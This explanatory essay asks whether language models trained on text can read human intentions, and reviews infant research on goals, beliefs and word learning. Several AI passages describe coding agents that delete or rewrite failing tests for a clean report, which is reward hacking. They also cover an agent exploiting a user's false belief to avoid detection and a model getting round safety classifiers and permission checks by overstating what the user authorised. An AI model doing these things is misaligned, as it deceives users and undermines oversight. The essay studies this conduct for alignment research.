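# Can systems trained on text alone grasp human intentions well enough to be aligned?

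## What would it take for a text-trained system to grasp what people intend?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. People now give such systems work that used to go to a colleague, and a good colleague works out what the person asking wants as well as what their sentences mean. Intention-reading means working out what another agent is trying to do, or what a speaker is trying to communicate, from behaviour, words and context. Children practise it on faces, hands and objects before they produce a sentence, whereas a language model starts with written text.

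Suppose a programmer is working with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. Her project has automated tests, short programs that run parts of the software and check the results. Three of them fail, so she types "make the failing tests pass". The agent could find and repair the bug. It could also delete the three tests, so that the test run shows no failures. Deleting a test arguably doesn't make it pass, but the agent could instead rewrite each test to pass whatever the software does, which would be no better. Anyone who has worked in an office would know that she wants the bug repaired, even though she didn't specify that.

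### How a language model learns

Language models do not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then has one task, next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual token would have received a little more probability. Put formally, training lowers the average, over the whole body of text, of

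−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The formula has no term for truth, the author, or the author's intentions. If a model learns anything about intentions at this stage, it does so because that lowers its prediction error.

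This is pretraining, the first and longest stage. The text includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. The resulting model continues text and is not yet an assistant. Given the programmer's request, it might add a second request or a colleague's complaint about the tests, since either could follow it on a web page.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the main methods in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of requests with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning does not need human raters when a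 task can be scored automatically, as in a simulated software project where the reward depends on the tests passing. This could cause trouble for the programmer at lunch, because a model that deletes failing tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the code, unless the scoring penalizes it. Developers therefore work on alignment during both pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

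### What a person means, wants and believes

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of speaker meaning, what a person intends to convey by an utterance, in his 1957 article "Meaning". Roughly, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to have some effect on a hearer, and to intend that the hearer's recognition of that intention help produce the effect. For example, a dinner guest who says "it's getting late" to her husband means that they should go home, though her words only remark on the hour. He works out what she means by asking himself why she would say this to him now.

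What a person means still differs from what she wants. The programmer's instruction means that the agent should fix the software until the tests pass. She wants working software, perhaps by Friday, and she might well want to be told that one of the three tests is wrong. She did not mean that by her instruction, because it had not occurred to her. If she had typed "just delete them all" in anger, she might have meant exactly that, yet not wanted it by the afternoon.

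People have long wanted computers to work out what users mean from what they type. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column in Quanta Magazine, describes a command in the Symbolics Lisp Machine's operating system called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A user could type it after an error, and the machine would guess the intended command. It was right surprisingly often. But the error message had already shown that something was wrong with what the user typed, and an action such as deleting three test files raises no error.

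Predicting what people will do requires knowing what they believe as well as what they want. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The best-known test of it is the false belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The person taking the test has to say where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back.

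To answer "the blue cupboard", a child has to set aside what she herself knows. Maxi's belief must be false because, if the chocolate had stayed where it was, a child could get the answer right by pointing to it without thinking about Maxi at all. Children come to solve the task between about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann's summary. To try it on a language model, an experimenter writes the story down, stops at "Maxi looks for the chocolate in the", and compares the probabilities of "blue" and "green". A weakness of the written version is that the model may have seen the story and its answer in training, since so many papers and textbooks retell it.

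The programmer back from lunch is in Maxi's position. If the agent has deleted the tests, she sees a clean report and believes her software works. An agent that kept track of what she has and has not seen could predict this and either warn her or use her belief to avoid getting caught.

A correct answer does not show how a model arrived at it, so researchers also study its internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. These activations change with context. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the activations for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sport, then only the sport once the model has taken account of "baseball" earlier in the sentence.

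A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether Maxi saw the chocolate move. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A causal intervention tests whether it does. Researchers change the activations, for example by substituting those from a story where Maxi watched his mother, and check whether the model's answer changes from blue to green as their hypothesis predicts.

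### Four conditions

For a text-trained system to grasp intentions well enough to be aligned, four things have to be true:

1. Text carries evidence of what people intend.
2. Training extracts that evidence.
3. The system uses what it has extracted in new situations.
4. The system acts on it.

Each of these conditions can hold while the next fails. For example, programmers' written discussions contain plenty of evidence about purposes, such as explanations of why somebody changed a line or rebukes to a colleague who disabled a test to get his work through. A learner may still be unable to pick up that evidence. Millière and Buckner describe an early method of representing a sentence by averaging its words' vectors, which discards their order. A learner using this method could not distinguish "Maxi saw his mother" from "his mother saw Maxi", and more text of the same sort would not help.

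A system may also absorb something without being able to apply it to new cases. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up replies a large team wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner's null hypothesis is that language models are Blockheads. They reject it because models also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs, but they take seriously the worry that test questions have leaked into that data. A student who copies an answer key he found online shows very little about his intelligence. Similarly, a coding agent could absorb the advice never to delete a failing test but miss that it applies in a project where tests are called "sanity checks".

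Suppose the agent does make the connection and correctly predicts that the programmer would be annoyed to find her tests gone. It may still delete them because its training rewarded clean reports. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them among the model's overeager habits. On a set of impossible coding problems, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, less than any earlier model in the comparison, and still cheated 20.0% of the time when the prompt warned against it. The warning should have reduced cheating further if the only problem were that the model didn't know what the user wanted.

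Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own. So it acted on the user's wish to have the task done but went against her wish to control how it was done.

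Many of these failures look alike from the outside. The programmer cannot tell from the missing files whether the agent never represented her purpose, failed to connect it with this project, or represented it and went ahead anyway. Good behaviour doesn't show that the agent grasps intentions either. If a developer barred it from touching test files, it would behave correctly here without grasping any intentions, but the rule would fail if the programmer wanted an obsolete test removed.

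### Intent alignment

A system that tries to do what its user wants is usually called intent aligned. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific term "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant who goes to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned assistant would also use judgement about when to ask H, weighing how much the choice matters to H and how sure it already is against the annoyance of the question.

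By this standard, an agent that deletes the tests because it misread the request may be aligned but incompetent, while one that read the request correctly and deleted them anyway is misaligned. Reading intentions correctly is therefore not enough for alignment, and an aligned agent can sometimes misread them. It does need some ability to read them, however. Christiano grants that calling an assistant aligned with H may be meaningless if it cannot recognise or communicate with H, and it is hard to see how a system could try to do what H wants without representing H as wanting something.

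Christiano also calls his definition extremely imprecise. He warns against equating a system's motives with the objective its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans pursue many other things. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". It is also hard to say where honest error stops. An agent that is wrong about its user in nearly every respect may behave just like an agent with its own aims, and its good intentions would be little comfort to the user.

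### Which systems learn from text alone?

A text-only model is one whose pretraining data is text, including code and transcripts, with no images, sound or physical action. Few leading systems still fit that description. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, broken down by kind of data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* indexes 80 of these summaries and lists 46 other models for which AIAL could find none. AIAL also grades the summaries, and gives OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summaries are detailed enough to establish which kinds of data were used, but little else.

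GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It answers in text. OpenAI adds that it used audiovisual material through captions, transcripts, metadata or related text, so much of the audio and video may have reached the model as text. Anthropic (2026) lists text and images as the data its crawlers collected for Claude Opus 5, and its newer flagship reads detailed images and PDFs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

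Most of the remaining text-only models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as the only modality of DeepSeek V4, a family released in April 2026 with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA lists the training data of a later version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, as more than 10 trillion tokens of text. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a comparison of European summaries, includes another text-only model, Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4.

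Text-only models are disappearing even here. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which has native visual understanding, and began phasing V4-Pro out of its own service. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI had already made Kimi K2 multimodal by further pretraining it on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, and the company describes its later Kimi K3 as natively multimodal. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes text, images or video, and was the top-scoring open-weight model when Franzen (2026) reported its release in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. Swiss AI Initiative (2026) also lists images among the training data for version 1.5 of Apertus, the Swiss public-interest model.

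Models learn from more than raw text and pictures. DeepSeek also trained V4 on question-and-answer pairs, which its researchers wrote or produced automatically. Anthropic has crowd workers choose between a model's responses, and OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score. This can matter a great deal. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same pretrained base as its predecessor but far more reinforcement learning. "Text-only" therefore describes how a model's training began, and by the time people use the model as an assistant, it has usually also learned from judgements of answers or from rewards.

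The text-only case still matters because it isolates what language alone can teach. If a text-only model solves a new version of the Maxi story, text was enough for it to learn how. If a model trained on both text and film solves it, we can't tell which of the two taught it the link between seeing and knowing. A text-only model's failure is less informative, since the model may have been too small. Comparing models before and after image training doesn't easily settle the question either. Kimi K2.5's extra pretraining mixed pictures with more text, so a difference between it and Kimi K2 could come from either.

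Some failures point to what writers leave out. In another false belief task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann relate that GPT-3.5 passed this task but failed a version from 2023 in which Ullman made the bag transparent. The model did not register that the character's belief would be different now that she could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later traced many such errors to gaps in what the models had learned about the physical world. Many of the errors went away once the text stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, which people seldom write down.

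## Do children read intentions before they have grammar?

A baby can learn that people see through clear plastic by watching what they look at and reach for, and she has about a year to watch before she says her first word. By the end of that year, infants respond to what other people are trying to do, and most start combining words six months to a year later. The evidence that children respond to other people's goals before they have grammar is fairly good. It is mixed for what other people know and weak for what they believe.

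Grammar is the set of rules for combining words in a language. These rules let "the dog chased the girl" and "the girl chased the dog" describe different events with the same words. A child has some grammar once she can use word order to tell which event a sentence describes, which may be months before she can say either sentence.

### Experiments on people who cannot talk

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure where they look and what they do. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same event until she loses interest. The experimenter then changes something, and if the infant looks longer, she has presumably noticed the change. Other experiments compare how long infants look at expected and unexpected events, or use an eye tracker to record whether they look at the place where somebody is about to act. In interactive experiments, an adult plays with the infant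 while researchers note whether the infant reaches, copies the adult or loses patience.

In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that an infant's long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. They review the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium whose laboratories run the same experiment on hundreds of infants. Its first project confirmed that infants prefer the melodic way adults talk to babies. The next three tested whether toddlers track what a person knows, whether infants learn abstract patterns in speech and whether infants prefer helpful characters. These gave null results or effects opposite to those predicted.

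### Reading goals

Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) give the best-known account of how children come to understand other people's actions, in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. They distinguish a goal, the result a person has in mind, from an intention, the plan he has chosen for reaching it. A man cutting up a box may be opening it or making kindling, depending on his goal. Goals also nest, as when someone fetches a key to open a box and opens the box to get the birthday present inside. In the same way, the programmer wants passing tests as a means to working software.

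On this account, infants at about 6 months know that people move by themselves, and they have learned what people usually do. By 9 months they understand that people pursue goals and keep trying until they succeed. By 14 months they begin to grasp that people choose one plan over another for a reason.

The best-known result at 6 months comes from a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward. Infants watched a hand reach several times for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it followed the first toy to its new place. They showed no such difference when a garden-tool claw did the reaching. Researchers often take this as evidence that 6-month-olds see reaching as directed at a goal. Tomasello and colleagues think it shows less, since an infant could have learned that people tend to go back to the same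 object without any idea of why they do.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested infants with moving dots instead of hands. The infants watched a large dot jump over an obstacle to reach a small dot, again and again, until they got bored. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants of 9 and 12 months regained interest when the large dot made the same jump with nothing in its way, but not when it took a new, straight path to the small dot. They seem to have expected the dot to take the efficient route to its goal. Infants of 6 months did not show this pattern.

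Failed actions are a better test, because the infant never sees the result the person wants. Tanya Behne and colleagues had an adult pass toys across a table to infants of 6 to 18 months. Sometimes he did not hand over a toy, either because he was unwilling to or because he could not get it out of a container. The infant did not get the toy in either case. From 9 months, infants reached or turned away more when the adult was unwilling than when he was struggling. They were also more patient with an adult who dropped a toy than with one who held it out to tease them. The 6-month-olds made neither distinction.

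Older infants can act on another person's goal themselves. In Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 experiment, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail at tasks such as pulling apart a small dumbbell. They tended to complete the task rather than copy the failed attempt. Tomasello and colleagues cite evidence that infants do this from 15 months of age.

In 2005, the evidence that infants understand choices between plans rested on only a single study. In it, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching a box with his head. Half of them saw him do it with his hands free, and the other half saw him do it while clutching a blanket around his shoulders. The infants used their own heads more often if his hands had been free. Apparently they reasoned that a man who could have used his hands must have had some purpose in using his head, whereas the man in the blanket had no choice.

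At about 12 months, infants also start trying to influence what other people attend to. When they point at something, they are satisfied if an adult looks back and forth between it and them and says something friendly about it, but not if the adult only looks at it or only smiles at them. They appear to want joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does too.

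Tomasello and colleagues emphasize the wish to share goals and attention because chimpanzees seem to read goals without it. Chimpanzees waited more patiently for a person who was fumbling with their food than for one who was withholding it. But they do not point things out to each other, and when Tomasello and colleagues wrote, no published experiment had shown two chimpanzees taking complementary roles in a task. Human infants do this early. After putting a toy into a basket that an adult is holding, some 12-month-olds and more 18-month-olds will hold out the basket for the adult to take a turn. If Tomasello and colleagues are right, a child needs the wish to share goals and attention, as well as the ability to read goals, to develop language.

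Others doubt that either chimpanzees or infants read minds. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that chimpanzees understand only behaviour, and the same argument can apply to a 9-month-old. She may only have noticed that adults who fumble with a toy usually hand it over in the end. Each of these experiments has a possible explanation of this kind, but each needs a different one, and an infant has little experience of dots jumping over obstacles. It is simpler to suppose that she represents something like a goal, even if she has no idea what it is like to have one.

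### Sounds, words and word order

While infants are learning about people, they are also learning about speech. An early task is to find the words, since speakers do not pause between them. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can do this from the order of syllables alone. A speech synthesizer read out four invented three-syllable words in random order for two minutes, in a flat voice without breaks, so that the infants heard something like "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The only clue to where words began and ended was the transitional probability of each pair of syllables:

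p(Y | X) = frequency of X followed by Y / frequency of X

Within a word, the probability that one syllable would follow another was 1, because "da" always came after "bi". Across a boundary between words, it was about one third. The infants then heard the words again, along with strings that joined the end of one word to the start of another. The 24 infants listened to the joined strings for 7.60 seconds on average and to the real words for 6.77 seconds, apparently because the joined strings were less familiar. The difference is under a second, but Aslin (2017), who co-authored the original experiment, counts dozens of later confirmations in *Statistical learning*. No ManyBabies project has yet repeated the experiment.

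Infants learn transitional probabilities in speech, a very simple form of next-token prediction, shortly before they start to read other people's goals.

Whether infants can also learn abstract patterns is much less clear. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played 7-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). When tested with new syllables, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, and that simple neural networks of the time could not. Other researchers soon built networks that reproduced the result.

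The infant result now looks doubtful. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in a new version of the experiment. Average listening times hardly differed between old and new patterns, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about 30 to 1. Only one of 31 samples showed the effect on its own. The new version's different syllables might have mattered, but an earlier replication with the original recordings and 96 Dutch infants had also failed. Infants may still learn such patterns in everyday life, where they hear far more speech than the experiment's two minutes. For now, the evidence on early learning from form suggests that infants are sensitive to which sounds go together, but not that they learn a simple grammar.

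Infants may connect some words with things before they pass any of the tests of failed actions. According to the review in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, they recognise their own name at 4.5 months, and at 6 months they look at a video of the right parent when they hear "mummy" or "daddy". Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported in 2012 that infants of 6 to 9 months also look at the right picture when a parent names a food or a body part. The Norwegian study itself found such knowledge only when word frequency gave the infants an additional cue.

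Young infants may not yet connect words with what people are about to do. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes experiments in which an agent reached for one of two objects while infants heard an unfamiliar word. When the word changed, infants of 7 months still expected her to reach for the same object. At 12 months, they realised that the new word might mean a change of plan, but they could not work out, as an adult would, that she would now want the other object. They looked about equally long whichever object she took. In these experiments, infants could use an agent's past reaching to predict her actions before they could make much use of her words.

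Tomasello and colleagues date the real beginning of linguistic communication to about 13 or 14 months. Children begin to understand word order soon afterwards. In experiments that Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff published in 1996, children of about 17 months saw two videos side by side and heard a sentence such as "Big Bird is tickling Cookie Monster". They looked longer at the video in which Big Bird did the tickling, though most children don't begin to put two words together themselves until they are between 18 and 24 months old.

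By 24 months, children also use a word's place in a sentence to work out whether it refers to an object or an action. *How Early is Infants' Attention to Objects and Actions Shaped by Culture?* summarises experiments in the United States, Korea and China in which children watched a girl petting a toy dog. Some heard that she was "petting the blick" and others that she was "blicking the dog". Children of this age tend to link a new noun to the object and a new verb to the action.

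The table sets these findings side by side, with ages that are averages and vary a good deal between children.

| Age | Understanding of other people | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Expect a hand to return to the same object | Connect "mummy" and "daddy" with the right parent, and perhaps know a few other words |
| 8 months | | Pick out syllables that regularly occur together |
| 9 to 12 months | Expect efficient action, and tell unwilling adults from clumsy ones | Begin to treat a new word as a possible sign of a new action |
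| 12 to 15 months | Point to share interest, and take account of why an adult used an odd method | Start to communicate with words |
| 15 to 18 months | Complete an action that an adult failed to finish | Use word order to tell who did what |
| 18 to 24 months | | Combine words |
| 24 months | | Link new nouns to objects and new verbs to actions |

Infants thus respond to goals about six months before they show that they understand word order. This timing alone does not show whether they need the first ability to acquire the second.

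### How well do the findings on goals hold up?

Most of the experiments on goals used different displays and procedures, so it is hard to know whether their results can be combined. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) put six tasks into a common format, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Each task consists of short silent animations in which a simple shape without eyes or limbs moves around a grid. The main experiment included 58 infants aged 11 months, who watched at home over Zoom, with 47 to 49 of them on each task.

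They succeeded on two tasks, looking longer when a shape that had always gone to one object went to a different one, and when a shape took a detour that was no longer necessary. These tasks are versions of Woodward's and Gergely's experiments, and infants had passed both in an earlier round. The first result was barely significant in the main experiment (p = 0.049).

On the other four tasks, infants showed no reliable difference. They gave no sign of expecting a newcomer to have its own goals, of accepting that a shape might change its goal when a barrier blocked the first, or of finding it odd when a shape fetched a key it did not need. Some of these failures may be due to the displays. For example, the key was new to the infants, whereas earlier experiments had let infants handle a new tool first. In the remaining task, the shape had made pointless detours from the start. Stojnić and colleagues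 suggest that infants expect even such a shape to become efficient in new surroundings, because their reactions to it did not differ significantly from their reactions to the shape that had been efficient. This is weak support, because the infants had not reliably passed this task.

The eye-tracking results are less consistent. In pilot studies for ManyBabies 2, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues found that toddlers looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it (*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, 2025). Kampis, Kármán and colleagues cite a 2019 multi-laboratory replication in which infants anticipated the path of an action rather than its goal (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 2021). An infant who expects a familiar movement to continue along the same path is not reading the agent's intention.

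In a well-known 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched a character struggle to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants then preferred the helper. ManyBabies 4, reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), repeated this in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Only 49.34% chose the helper, almost exactly chance. This result is weaker evidence against the idea that infants can read goals than it may seem, because preferring the helper also requires taking sides. An infant might well see that the climber wants to get up the hill and not care who helps it.

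Infants probably read simple goals before they have grammar. Experiments with dots, shapes and live adults all support this for infants aged 9 to 12 months, using measures of both looking and interaction. Greater certainty would be rash because the first four ManyBabies projects did not repeat the experiment with unwilling and clumsy adults, and famous infant findings have held up poorly when retested with larger samples.

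### Infants and neural networks

Stojnić and colleagues also gave their six tasks to three neural networks, none of which was a language model. The networks learned from thousands of similar animations, two by predicting the shape's next movement and one by predicting the next frame of the video. The researchers used the size of a network's prediction error to measure surprise, as they used looking time for infants.

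The networks reacted differently from infants. When the two objects changed places, one network predicted that the shape would go to the old location, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that a shape that had moved efficiently would keep doing so, even more strongly than the infants expected it. But they did not predict efficient movement from a shape that had taken pointless detours. One network appeared to understand that a shape would switch goals when its first goal became unreachable. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that it had only learned that shapes move to objects and that barriers block them, which would be enough to pass this task.

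A hypothetical observer that was never surprised by anything matched the infants' pattern more closely than any of the three networks did. Its error was 0.143, compared with 0.297 to 0.492 for the networks, partly because the infants' own preferences were slight. Still, the result shows that a system can be trained on a lot of goal-directed movement, predict it well in training and learn something other than goals.

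This 2023 result comes from small networks trained on only one family of animations, so it does not show what a much larger model could learn from film or from text. The tasks also suit some approaches better than others. Programs that infer goals from actions had done well on similar problems, but someone has to tell them which shapes are agents and which are objects, while an infant watching a screen gets no such help.

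### What other people can see and know

Reading a goal from a reach does not require an infant to consider what the other person has seen. In an experiment by Tomasello and Katharina Haberl, an adult played with two objects together with a 12- or 18-month-old. A third object was familiar to the infant but new to the adult. He then exclaimed over the three objects and asked for "it", gesturing vaguely at all of them. Infants tended to hand him the one that was new to him, which required them to keep track of what he had experienced as well as what he was looking at now.

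When an adult looked behind a barrier, other 12-month-olds moved to where they could see behind it too, which suggests they knew he could see something they could not. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) found a limit to this ability in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?* They give the example of two friends sharing a menu at a restaurant table. If the menu stands upright between them, only one can see the text, but if it lies flat, both can see it and one sees it upside down.

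Thirty-two toddlers aged 14 and 15 months watched an actor point to one of two pictures, with screens hiding one picture from him and the other from them. They expected his actions to depend on what he could see. In seven other experiments with 206 toddlers, the actor and the toddler could both see the pictures, but from different directions, so a face that was upright for him was upside down for the toddler. Toddlers did not interpret his reaching according to how the picture looked to him in any of these experiments. Children aged 4 and 5, who answered questions in words, did work out his goal from how the pictures looked to him.

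ManyBabies 2, the most extensive test of whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, measured whether people look ahead to different places depending on whether an agent knows where its target is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, even though toddlers in the pilots had anticipated simple goals. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or have it but don't show it in where they look.

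There is some reason to suspect the second. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) describe two interactive studies in which infants responded to an adult at a box according to what she had seen earlier. If she had reason to think a toy was inside, they behaved as though she wanted the toy, and otherwise as though she wanted to open the empty box. Toddlers may keep better track of people they are dealing with than of strangers in a film. Small interactive studies may also produce more false positives than a large preregistered experiment.

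Toddlers seem to take some account of what others can see by 12 to 15 months, around the time of their first words and shortly before they show any grasp of word order. Researchers have not settled whether toddlers understand that someone who did not see an event does not know about it, even at an age when many already combine words.

### The dispute over beliefs

Until 2005, most psychologists thought children came to understand false beliefs at about 4, when they start giving correct answers to stories like the one about Maxi. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon then reported signs of this understanding in 15-month-olds. The infants watched an agent hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy later moved to the other box without her seeing. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy was than when she reached into the one where she had left it. They apparently expected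 her to act on her outdated belief.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra followed this in 2007 with an eye-tracking experiment on 25-month-olds. In the film, a puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes beneath two windows, while a woman watches from behind. She turns away, and the puppet takes the ball out of the scene. The windows then light up, which in earlier clips meant that she was about to reach through one of them. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked at the window above the box where the woman last saw the ball. They seemed to expect her to reach there by mistake, and they could not simply have been looking at the ball, since it was gone.

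Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study with almost the same film and 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. As in the original, the main analysis kept only children who had correctly anticipated an easier action, in which the woman knew where the ball was. Of the 90 children who paid enough attention, 49 passed this check. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side when the woman had a false belief, slightly fewer than the 24 or 25 expected from guessing.

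Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) had also failed to find the effect, first in 48 children aged 2 to 3 years and then in 78 children aged 25 months (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*). *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports another false belief experiment, in which only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place that the actor's belief predicted. With so few infants, this too is consistent with chance.

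Two-year-olds may still have some idea of false beliefs despite these failures. Kampis and colleagues point out that the children in their study did not reliably predict the woman's action even when she knew where the ball was, so their failure when she was mistaken is weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs. Adults, who certainly understand that people can be mistaken, have also failed to look at the correct place in a version where the object moves to a second box. The film is a poor test, and the original 2007 result may have been due to chance. Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment used another method, so these failures do not refute it, but researchers have had trouble repeating results from other non-verbal methods as well.

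Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children come to understand beliefs in two steps. Infants and toddlers first respond in a practical way to a misinformed person they are dealing with. At preschool age, children can step back, judge that someone's view of the world is wrong, and predict what that person will do because of it. This would explain why a toddler might help a confused adult in the room but fail to predict what a woman in a film will do. However, it does not resolve all the doubts about the early evidence, since Woo and colleagues note that young children also do not succeed consistently in non-verbal helping tasks when an adult is mistaken about what an object is.

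Infants may have some practical sensitivity to false beliefs, but nobody has yet shown it reliably enough to conclude that it comes before grammar. The earliest firm evidence comes from children who can answer the question about Maxi, and by then they have usually been putting words together for about two years.

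## Does reading intentions make language possible, or does language teach children about minds?

Infants grasp goals before they learn grammar. This early grasp might be what allows them to learn words at all, or it might have little to do with grammar, like walking. Most children walk before they talk in sentences, but children who never walk still learn to talk. Children reason about beliefs only after years of conversation, so language may come first in this case. Perhaps talking with people is how they find out that others can be wrong about the world.

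### Working out what a word refers to

A child who hears a new word has to work out which of the things around her it names. Parents often name things their children aren't looking at, so she can't reliably assume the word names whatever she is looking at. If a father says "whisk" as he reaches for one while his daughter is busy with a spoon, she will think spoons are called whisks unless she notices what he is attending to.

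Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested whether infants use a speaker's gaze to work out which toy she is naming. Forty-eight infants aged 14 to 19 months heard an experimenter give new toys invented names. Sometimes she looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes a different one. She later asked half of the infants questions such as "Where's the peri?" and asked the other half which toy they liked, to check that correct answers did not just reflect a favourite. When she had named a toy the infant was not looking at, only the 18- and 19-month-olds later picked the right one. The 14- and 15-month-olds did not form a stable link between name and toy even when she named the toy they were already looking at.

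*Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes another of Baldwin's experiments, in which the child hears an object's name while the object is out of sight. The experimenter first shows the child two new objects several times, one on each side of a table, then hides each in its own bucket. She looks into one bucket and says "Modi!", then takes out the object from the *other* bucket, so the child sees that object first after hearing the word. When later asked for the modi, children still tended to hand over the object from the bucket the experimenter had looked into.

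This result has a simpler explanation, because each object always appeared on its own side of the table. A child could connect "modi" with a place and then with the object she remembered being there, without any idea of what the experimenter meant. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* defends this kind of account with experiments in which children's learning depended on whether the objects stayed in the same places.

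Memory for places does not so easily explain a third experiment, by Baldwin and colleagues. Children looked at a new object while an adult said a new word. The adult was either attending to the object with the child or speaking from out of sight, where the child believed she was on the phone. The children heard the word while looking at the object in both conditions, but they appeared to learn it only from the adult who was with them. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* reports a similar comparison with 24-month-olds. When asked to point to the named object, the children succeeded only if the adult had been interacting with them when she said the word, but their eyes went to the right object in both conditions. Children seem to pick up associations between sounds and things from anyone, but they may need a speaker to address them before they treat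 a sound as a name.

Infants can use a speaker's gaze a little earlier than Baldwin's first experiment suggests. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021), a review of 77 articles, describes an experiment in which 15-month-olds learned names from a film of a woman turning towards one of two objects. The skill is still fragile at 18 months. When the other object lit up and rotated, 18-month-olds no longer learned the name of the object the adult was looking at, though 24-month-olds did. Infants of 18 months also followed a robot's gaze to an object but did not learn the name the robot gave it, whereas they did learn names from a person. This suggests that gaze does more for them than show them where to look.

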